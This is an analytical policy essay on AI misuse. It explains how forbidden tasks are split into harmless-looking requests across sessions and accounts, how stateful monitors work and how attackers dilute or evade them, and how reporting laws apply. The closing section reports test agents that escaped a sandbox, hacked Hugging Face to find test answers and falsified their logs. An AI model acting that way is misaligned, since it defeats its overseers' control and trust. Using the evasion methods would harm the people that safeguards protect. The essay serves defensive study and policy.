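The provider can also check whether a user's later requests fit their explanation. Someone testing a home network should not need to manage thousands of other people's televisions, and someone competing in a hacking contest should be attacking practice systems rather than live cameras. The same check can work in biology, for instance when someone who claims to be designing a vaccine never asks about anything a vaccine would require.

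A separate stateful monitor should probably make the comparison, because the model helping the user may already have accepted the user's story. In the email case, the model saw the conflicting file names but explained them away. A monitor could compare the files with the original explanation without also having to please the user or finish the task. It would also need to connect separate conversations, since Axios reported that some hackers started new sessions partway through a job to get past restrictions.

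The comparison takes time because the user first has to do something inconsistent with the explanation. By then the model may have supplied the most useful part of its help, as it did with the denial-of-service tool. The provider can reduce this risk by withholding the most dangerous help until it has seen enough of the project to assess the explanation. That would also delay honest users, and a patient offender could spend a few days doing ordinary work to build a believable history.

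Some legitimate projects will look inconsistent, for example when a client adds a new system halfway through a test or a tester traces a flaw into a supplier's software. Most mismatches will probably be false alarms, so the monitor should pause the work and ask for an explanation rather than ban the user.

The monitor will also miss people whose activity matches their stated purpose. A hired security tester and a thief can both find a flaw, prove that it works and ask the model to write a clear report. The tester then sends the report to the system's owner, while the thief offers it to a buyer in a private message that the AI provider never sees.

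## How a forbidden task is split into innocuous steps

Task splitting lets a user describe only small parts of a task to the model without revealing the whole, whereas a user who lies about the task still has to describe it.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of a robotics project. Someone building a robot could ask about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third, without ever mentioning the robot. The builder then works out how the three answers fit together and makes the machine.

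Suppose an AI company forbade its model to help anyone build a robot. A filter that reads one request at a time would find nothing to block. A question about batteries could come from someone repairing an electric bicycle, and one about calibrating a sensor from someone with a weather station. The company could block all questions about batteries, motors and sensors, but then it would turn away these people as well as the robot builder.

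A user with a forbidden goal *h* sends requests *q*₁ to *qₖ*, whose answers together are enough to achieve *h*, though no single answer is. Each request is in effect dual-use. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a more accurate classifier would not help, because an honest user and one who is splitting a forbidden task differ only in what they will do with the answer.

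Splitting works only if the task can be divided into parts that look harmless and somebody knows which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. A novice may know neither, but a second AI model can do the planning and combining, and an open-weight model with its safeguards removed will do so without refusing. Criminals have already begun to split their work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, some users in the Cisco Talos logs spread a job over several sessions and files.

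### Why safer answers are less useful

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, turn this dilemma into mathematics. They measure harm by what a person learns, whether or not the model ever says anything forbidden. Suppose a forbidden question has one correct answer. Let *p*₀ be the person's confidence in that answer before talking to the model, and *p*₁ their confidence afterwards. The leak is then

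*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀).

Using natural logarithms, someone whose confidence in the right answer rises from 10% to 90% gains 1.98 units. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% also becomes nine times as confident, but gains only 0.02 units because they still hardly believe the answer.

A safeguard meets the paper's standard if the expected leak from one exchange stays below a limit, *ε*, whatever the person asks and whatever they already know (within a range the provider has to specify). Over *k* exchanges in separate conversations, the total leak is at most *kε* plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the person already knew. In that case, a provider that can tolerate a total leak of 1 unit over 20 questions has to keep each answer below 0.05. It has to apply this limit to everyone because it doesn't know which conversations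 belong together.

The paper measures usefulness to an honest user in the same way, by how much an answer teaches them about their own question. It proves that this usefulness cannot exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the leak limit *ε*
- the uncertainty that would remain about the honest question if one already knew the answer to the forbidden one
- the amount by which the exchange can raise confidence in harmless answers to the forbidden question.

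The bound uses the forbidden question and prior knowledge that make the last two quantities smallest together. If the honest question has little to do with anything forbidden, the second quantity is large and the bound doesn't limit how helpful the model can be. But if the forbidden answer would also settle the honest question, the second quantity falls to zero, and the honest user can learn little more than *ε* unless the third quantity is large. A vaccine designer who asks about viral surface proteins is close to this case.

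These results rest on strong assumptions. The provider has to list the forbidden questions, estimate what attackers already know and limit how many questions they can ask. The proof also treats usefulness only as information, although many people use a model to save time on things they already understand. Nobody could calculate these quantities for a real chatbot, so a provider can't use the theorem to set a threshold. But it does explain why the conflict persists however good the filter becomes. The limit on the total leak also assumes that the safeguard has no record of earlier conversations, which need not hold if the provider keeps a history.

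### Testing what a splitter gains

Someone splitting up a forbidden task may have a weak model that will answer anything, but still want help from a strong model that refuses. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a set of tests based on this situation. The paper defines misuse uplift as the share of forbidden tasks a person completes by attacking the strong model, minus the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model completes 20% alone and the attack completes 60%, the uplift is 40 percentage points.

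Uplift can be measured only on questions that the weak model can't answer and the strong model refuses to answer. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidate questions. A question was kept only if several strong but less guarded models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. That left only 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. In the main test on the biology questions, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into parts, sent them to the strong model and used the replies to choose an answer. Each attack method could call the strong model at most 12 times per question.

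| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the most difference against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most of the questions when asked directly, so splitting could add less. Better refusal training may therefore push attackers towards splitting, which refusals do less to stop.

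These models are now old, and the test had only 50 multiple-choice questions. The answers counted as correct were simply those on which the strong models agreed. Picking the right option is also much easier than doing the laboratory work, so the uplift here is in knowledge only.

In the same year, Chen, Joshi and colleagues introduced DecomposedHarm, a larger benchmark of 4,634 tasks, in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Splitting tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average, though GPT-4o is an even older model and the figure is now out of date. A small, inexpensive monitor that read the requests in sequence stopped 93% of the attacks.

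Newer models still have the weakness. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven AI agents on DecompBench, which contains 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit logs or altering invoices, in a simulated company's computer systems. An AI model divided each task into three to nine parts, six on average. The researchers cleared the conversation between parts, as if each had come from a different account, but the agent's earlier work stayed in the company's files and databases.

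Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole. When they received the tasks in parts, the same agents refused at least one part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. They fully completed 43% to 68% of the split tasks, compared with at most 3% of the whole ones. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely refused even a whole task, but splitting the tasks still doubled its success rate to 32%.

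Most split tasks that failed did so because the agent made mistakes. Across the seven agents, 68% to 97% of the failures involved no refusal. These mistakes are poor protection against misuse, because they will probably disappear as agents become more competent. But the trend hasn't been steady. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies, apparently because they overthought the tasks.

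The researchers also gave the undivided tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It attempted all 253 and completed none, so an attacker would have needed a stronger agent.

Liao and colleagues tested whether better models make splitting more dangerous. They took 600 harmful goals, used one unguarded model to split each into five questions and join the answers, and changed only the model that answered. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, AI judges tended to rate the joined result as more useful when a larger model had answered the questions. GPT-5.2 withheld part of its answer about 19% of the time, but the rest was often still useful. AI judges can't replace experts, and some of these judges agreed poorly with one another. The finding is still plausible, because a model that gets better at answering ordinary questions also gets better at answering the parts of a forbidden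 task.

### The odds over twenty steps

Splitting a task into more requests gives the provider more chances to notice it. Suppose a monitor flags each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag in *n* steps is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 steps, this is 18% if *p* is 1% and 64% if *p* is 5%.

| Number of steps | At least one flag, 1% per step | At least one flag, 5% per step |
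|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

Someone splitting a task would therefore prefer a few large parts, but large parts are more likely to reveal its purpose. In DecompBench, three guard models (classifiers trained to spot harmful text) judged about 3% of the parts harmful. At that rate, a task split into six parts would have about a 17% chance of being flagged at all.

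Splitting also takes time. A full run of DecompBench took about 15 hours with whole tasks and 36 hours with split ones, or roughly 3.6 and 8.5 minutes per task. Some of that difference is probably because a refusal ends a task early. Splitting therefore delays an attacker who has software to do it by only minutes. A person who plans the parts, checks the answers and joins them by hand will need longer, perhaps days for a complicated project. For anyone who automates the work, exposure is probably a bigger drawback than delay.

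Assuming that steps are flagged independently overstates the provider's chance of catching a splitter. The same classifier judges every step, so a style of writing that gets past it once will probably get past it again. Suppose 10% of splitters write requests that the classifier flags half the time, and the other 90% write requests that it never flags. The average chance of a flag per step is still 5%. But over 20 steps the classifier catches almost all of the first group and none of the second, so the chance of catching a splitter is about 10%, compared with 64% if the steps were independent.

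Users who split a task can also learn from refusals. When the provider blocks a step, they know it raised suspicion and can try different wording. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew only which requests had gone through. This attacker succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted. A flag that leads only to a refusal may therefore help the attacker, while one that leads the provider to close the account at least deprives them of it.

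The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes that unflagged steps give the provider no information, but a monitor that keeps a record of earlier steps can combine signs of misuse that were each too weak to raise a flag.

### How a stateful monitor adds up suspicion

The simplest stateful monitor keeps a user's most recent requests and uses a model to assess their combined purpose. It can cover only a short history because the model can process a limited amount of text at once. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore tried keeping the most suspicious requests instead. Their monitor scores each new request, stores up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests, and passes them to a model that judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

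A later system, which Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, looks across accounts. It handles each request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the request for suspicion between 0 and 1.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things have similar numbers.
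3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. Each cluster keeps its suspicious entries, without duplicates, in order of score.
5. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the request alongside the worst earlier entries and decides whether to allow it.

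Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and the cluster's threshold is 2. Five requests from five accounts each score 0.45, so the monitor refuses none of them. If they are in the same cluster, their scores add up to 2.25, which is above the threshold, and the language model examines them together. About 99% of requests never reach this last step, so most users notice no delay.

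*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that a monitor cannot rely on the average risk per turn alone. If those five requests came from one user who also sent 95 harmless ones scoring zero, the average would be only 0.02, while the sum of the five highest scores would still be 2.25.

Other monitors track answers or capabilities. *THRD* (2026) evaluates each answer after the user has received it and uses the result in its next decision. This is reasonable if a single answer rarely completes a harmful task, but when one does, the evaluation comes too late. *Magnet* (2026) looks at the capabilities a user has collected over several sessions, which is closer to what a provider wants to know. In the robotics example, it would check whether the user now has everything a robot needs, even if none of the questions seemed suspicious.

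### What these monitors catch

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues report how well the per-user monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard guard model that judged one request at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Adding a user's history raised the trained model's score on split tasks only slightly, to 0.79, but raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. The history seems to help most when the model reading it is good at reasoning.

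Brown, Bhargav and colleagues split cyberattacks into parts and hid them among ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. Splitting the work this way let a weaker model solve 37% to 40% of the test's hard security exercises, none of which it could solve alone, by directing GPT-5.2 agents that each knew only their own part.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 66% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.5% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 2.4% to 3.1%.

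This is a modest improvement, and it shrank as the harmless traffic grew. Real traffic contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so a provider would have to make the monitor much less sensitive to keep false alarms manageable.

The researchers then had six people who fully understood the monitor attack it for two months. Different names for the same files could scatter an attack over several clusters, and ambiguous entries sometimes stayed in a cluster's memory and caused false alarms. The team changed the design to reduce both problems. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who switched accounts kept reusing versions of the same trick.

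A monitor can also be right about an attack but wrong about when it becomes harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this with 17 monitor set-ups and about 6,200 transcripts, some based on DecomposedHarm. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. DecomposedHarm's own scoring accepts any flag up to the decisive request, so its 93% is easier to achieve.

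Most of the monitoring set-ups flagged between 78% and 96% of the split attacks when the researchers allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless transcripts. But only 14% to 50% of first flags came at the right time, and nearly all the others were early. Early flags are better than late ones for stopping an attack, but many of these fell on harmless preparation, where an automatic block would also stop honest users who prepare in the same way. The monitors also reacted to how a request sounded. Most of the better set-ups still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which an agent had refused as soon as the task turned harmful.

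### Long histories and unrelated requests

A user who splits up a harmful task can dilute their request history by mixing in ordinary requests. Suppose a monitor keeps the last 100 requests, and a user sends nine ordinary requests after each of 20 harmful steps. The whole task then takes 200 requests, and the monitor's record never contains more than ten of the harmful steps at once. An honest-looking user with a busy job may produce this pattern without trying.

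Keeping the most suspicious requests solves part of the problem, since ordinary ones no longer push them out. But this works only if the harmful steps score higher than the ordinary requests around them, and splitting a task well makes them score about the same. In tests by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, enough harmless requests still made every monitor much less precise. A 30-day usage log further limits how far back the monitor can look.

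Liao and colleagues built a system that searches a bank of past requests for those most likely to serve the same goal as a new request, then gives them all to a guard model. Ordinary search tools look for similar wording or subjects, which doesn't help here because battery chemistry and motor torque have little in common except the robot. The researchers therefore trained a small search model to match requests by purpose. One of the guard models recognised 50% of the harmful goals when given one related request and 77% when given five. With five, 91% of the goals it called harmful were harmful.

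The large number of requests barely affected this search. Among 50,000 requests from real users, the top result belonged to the same goal about 95% of the time. Requests on similar subjects but with different purposes reduced accuracy much more. Adding these, along with other split tasks, lowered the figure to 77% overall, and to between 51% and 62% for parts of harmful goals, depending on the search model. A guard model that receives the wrong search results may miss an attack or mistake an honest person's unrelated questions for a plot.

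### Accounts that nobody can link

All these monitors need some way to link related requests. Sun and colleagues studied the case where this is impossible because the attacker can always open another account that the provider can't connect to the others. They imagined an ideal defender that remembers every request from every account and knows exactly what each answer contributes.

Suppose three accounts ask for three parts of a forbidden task. They may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers who each need one part for their work. The requests and their timing are the same in both cases, so even this defender has to make the same decision in both.

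The defender can still stop the attack by refusing one necessary part to everyone. It refuses the fewest honest requests if it chooses the part that the fewest honest people want. Let *D* be the number of honest requests it would refuse by blocking one such part of every forbidden task, and *B* the average number it is willing to refuse. If the attacker gets only one attempt at each part, the lowest limit the defender can guarantee on the attacker's success rate across all the tasks is 1 − *B* ÷ *D*. With *D* at 1,000, refusing an average of 100 honest requests leaves the attacker a 90% chance. The formula assumes that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the matching ones and that the tasks don't share parts. Where tasks share parts, the defender does better because one refusal can disrupt several of them.

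The researchers tested this on 91 programming tasks with forbidden cyber purposes, along with 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within these limits, the best practical defence let 97.6% of attacks succeed in the main test. No defence reliably blocked the attacker's requests more often than the matching honest ones.

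A defender with a perfect record of which parts users had collected did no better. It stopped every attack when it pooled the record for all users, but it also refused 22% of the matching honest requests. With a separate record for each account, it refused no honest requests but stopped no attacks.

The defender does better if honest users keep stable, recognisable accounts and the attacker uses new ones, because it can then refuse certain requests from newcomers. In one such case, this stopped every attack while refusing about 0.8% of the matching honest requests. This advantage depends on allowing only one attempt at each part of the task. The attacker succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts per part and 92% of the time with 16.

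The test conditions favor the attacker. AI models wrote the honest requests to match the attacks, and nobody knows how often real users ask for the same pieces. New accounts are also free for the simulated attacker, whereas a real one has to pass an identity check or buy a false or resold account. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, or a price on new ones, as remedies. The result is therefore a good argument for combining monitors with identity checks, because only the checks can supply the links the monitor needs.

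Even with perfect identity checks, each company sees only the requests sent to it. Someone splitting a task can send some parts to OpenAI, others to Google and the rest to an open-weight model on a home computer. The companies could pool their logs, but each would then hold the private conversations of the others' customers. That loss of privacy seems hard to justify when the person could run the most revealing parts on the home model anyway.

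### The same trick with bank deposits

Bank customers were splitting up deposits to avoid scrutiny long before AI users were splitting up forbidden tasks. US banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so people with cash to hide made several smaller deposits. Someone with $45,000 could deposit $9,000 on each of five days without triggering a report.

In 1986, Congress made it a crime, known as structuring, to split up a transaction to avoid the report, even if every deposit is below the threshold and the money is honestly earned. Banks must also add together cash transactions that they know one person has made on the same day, which is a simple form of stateful monitoring.

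It is hard to prove why somebody split the money. A shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 every Friday because that is the shop's weekly revenue. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to show the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

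A similar rule for AI could forbid splitting a prohibited task to get around a safeguard. Investigators would need evidence of that purpose, such as a plan on the user's computer that lists the parts and what they are for. They wouldn't need to show that any single request was harmful or that the user had finished the task.

Requests are much harder to add up than deposits, though. Two deposits of $9,000 always total $18,000, but a question about batteries and another about motors could be for a robot, an electric bicycle or a school physics project. People also have far more innocent reasons to divide their work than their cash, and programmers learn to do it as good practice. A rule that treated many small requests as suspicious in themselves would mostly catch innocent users.

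## Mandatory reporting of threats, incidents and vulnerabilities

A US bank that suspects a customer of splitting deposits must tell the Treasury, in a document called a suspicious activity report. AI companies have no such general duty to report suspicious users. Lawmakers have instead created or proposed several narrower duties, which cover quite different things:

| Subject of the report | Who reports | Who receives it | Is it compulsory? |
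|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may hurt someone | The AI provider | Police | Not generally in the US or Canada |
| A serious incident involving a model | The model's developer | A state office or the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the incident meets the legal definition |
| A flaw in a software product | The product's manufacturer | Government cyber authorities | For exploited flaws in the EU and for all flaws in China |

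### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. CP24 (2026) reported that 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025. One of the later lawsuits alleges that the system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. About a dozen employees read the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal (Van Dort, 2026). After an internal debate, OpenAI closed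 the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

Two weeks after the killings, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, saying the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

After the ban, the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. OpenAI found the account only after the authorities published the attacker's name, and then reported it to the police.

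OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. According to O'Leary, a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in writing for not alerting the police.

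O'Leary dated the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, and Global News could not get a more precise date from the company. If the change came before the killings, rechecking recent bans might have brought this one to the RCMP in time. O'Leary doesn't mention doing this in the letter. Providers that loosen their criteria should probably recheck old cases, since they already have a short list of people whose conduct was bad enough for a ban.

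### Lawsuits over a call that nobody made

Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April, and 30 people who were at the school followed on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school board filed their own case on 21 September to make OpenAI pay public costs such as policing, health care and a new school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 Tumbler Ridge cases in that court, and no court has tested the allegations in any of them.

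The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. In the September complaints, people from the school also blame the company's public relations side, under its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that public relations did not influence it.

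Few people can judge who is right, because the conversations remain secret. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI refused the province's request for them. The province plans to amend its complaint if the court makes OpenAI produce the conversations.

The main legal argument comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court has yet applied this duty to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient, and in that case also knew who the target was, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and says it saw no imminent plan. But the province is asking only about one user, whom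 several employees had already discussed.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that a report would have made a difference. According to the province's complaint, one phone call could have prevented the killings, but the police would still have had to find grounds to act eight months before they happened. In the *Tarasoff* case, the psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims so that they can proceed in British Columbia, partly because they involve local policing, mental health care and gun regulation.

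### What Canada's Bill C-34 would change

US and Canadian law allow a provider to tell the police about an emergency. The US Stored Communications Act normally stops providers from giving the content of communications to the government, but allows it if they believe in good faith that somebody faces death or serious injury. Neither country generally requires providers to report such emergencies, so OpenAI broke no reporting law by not doing so.

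Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would regulate large chatbot services as well as social media, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. The text of House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) contains several provisions that bear on a case like Tumbler Ridge:

- The commission must issue guidelines on when a provider "should" notify the RCMP.
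- A chatbot must immediately interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.
- Providers must publish a safety plan and tell the commission what criteria they use for police referrals, "if any", and how many they made.
- Providers do not have to search their services for harmful content.

The suggested threshold for a report is low. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The provider would not have to find an imminent plan or an identified victim, so the account from June 2025 might well have qualified.

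But a guideline does not oblige providers to follow it. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum penalty for most violations as 3% of a company's global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater. These penalties apply to breaches of the act, its regulations or the commission's orders, and the bill does not clearly treat ignoring a guideline as such a breach. The government could go further through regulations, since the bill lets it prescribe other measures for dealing with users who express violent intentions.

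British Columbia wanted a binding rule. Its attorney general welcomed much of the bill but said it fell short of "a clear national reporting threshold" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Parliament could still add such a threshold. The House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in mid-November. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported on 5 December that only one day of public testimony remained before the committee considers amendments in the new year. Most of the debate has been about hate speech and banning under-16s from social media, so the police guidelines may receive little attention.

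### Should providers have to warn the police?

Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A company that decides privately whether to report a threat can change its threshold at any time, and it has reasons to avoid publicity. A legal duty would at least apply the same threshold to every provider.

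Van Dort proposes a tipline for violent threats, modelled on the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material. Under that system, providers that know of such material must report it to the CyberTipline, run by a non-profit centre that passes reports to the police. A provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation, and more for later ones. The proposed tipline would pass flagged conversations to independent experts, who would decide whether to involve the police. Van Dort also cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires online platforms to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, though it's unclear how far that duty applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

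The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that a law built around reporting would make companies disclose private conversations on a large scale and would rely too heavily on a last resort. The Centre would rather have the law regulate how companies design chatbots and assess their risks. OpenAI has raised the concern that unannounced police visits could harm young people who have done nothing. Some people also describe violent thoughts because they want help, and they may stop if they expect a chatbot to report them.

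Banking is a good example of what happens when the law makes silence riskier than reporting. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or some 12,600 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. Their systems produced roughly 16 million alerts that year, from which staff filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, the police or another agency followed up on 4% of its reports. If that rate held at every bank, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

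The banks paying for this work have an interest in making it look wasteful, and the 4% figure misses some uses. Investigators can search the reports in a government database without contacting the bank, and a report that seems useless today may connect two suspects years later. A threat of violence is different, because a report of one can help prevent the attack only if someone reads it in time.

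The CyberTipline has had the same trouble with volume. It received 36.2 million reports in 2023, and its staff marked about 64,000 of them as urgent. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which reports deserved attention first, partly because platforms left out useful details. Van Dort's panel of experts would help with this only if it had enough people to read the reports. If a provider with 500 million users reported one in 10,000 of them each year, the panel would receive 50,000 reports a year, or about 137 a day, from that provider alone.

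Heavy fines would lead to more reports. An Epoch Times opinion article, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of revenue will lead AI companies to monitor users more closely and disclose more conversations to the police. The article overstates the bill's demands, since the bill requires no search and only recommends reports. The objection would be much stronger against the binding duty that British Columbia wants, unless that duty were narrow.

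A duty to report only what a provider actually knows has the opposite problem, because a company can avoid it by not looking. A company that stores no conversations and employs few reviewers will rarely learn of anything it has to report. OpenAI faces its lawsuits partly because its system found the account and its staff read the posts. Lawmakers who don't want to penalize companies for monitoring would have to set a minimum standard for review as well as for reporting.

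A narrow duty to report seems better than leaving reporting discretionary, as it is now. The duty could cover serious threats that a human reviewer finds credible, even without a precise time or target, and reports could go to specialists before the police. This would produce far fewer reports than a duty to pass on every suspicion. But it would mostly catch people who state their intentions. An attacker who poses as a security tester gives the reviewer no threat to report, and the RCMP guidelines in Bill C-34 would cover risks of death or physical injury rather than stolen data.

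### Incidents that developers must report

Laws on frontier AI deal with events, such as a death or the theft of a model, rather than with suspicious users. The main ones differ in what they count and how long they allow:

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
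| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, under a definition that amendments brought closer to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher |

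Illinois's SB 315 adds another state definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer may have to assess one event under several laws.

In California, catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model's help with a biological weapon, as well as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue the largest developers if they don't. The report can be short. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, it includes the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model.

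In Europe, a voluntary code of practice makes the vague deadline more specific. Companies that sign it agree to make a first report within two days if their model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

These laws cover little of the misuse described in earlier sections. The Chinese state-backed group that used Claude against about 30 organisations stole information, but Anthropic did not report any deaths or damage near $1 billion. A similar campaign today would probably not meet California's definition, even though a report of it could help other developers know what to look for. The definition also does not cover attempts that a provider stops. Anthropic published its account of the group voluntarily.

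### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

The first major test of these definitions involved no malicious user. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Their cyber safeguards were switched off, and their only route to the open internet was an internal service that fetched software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they found a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test.

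Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test some days later. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated and found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local reports that the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

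At a hearing on 10 August, a senior official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later added that the law was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody had died, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion, so most of the definition clearly did not apply.

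The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that falsify their own logs come close to this. KQED explains that the law excludes safety evaluations, but the exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The dispute would then depend on how much catastrophic risk the breach revealed.

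State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. New York's legislature also passed a broader definition in 2025, before the amendments. It included a model acting on its own initiative if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which describes the breach fairly well.

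The European definition is also open to dispute. A cyberattack on another company seems to be the kind of serious breach that the code of practice requires developers to report within five days. But the AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before its release, and at least one of the models was unreleased. A developer could therefore argue that the reporting rules don't cover the most dangerous part of its work, when safeguards are off and outsiders have never seen the model.

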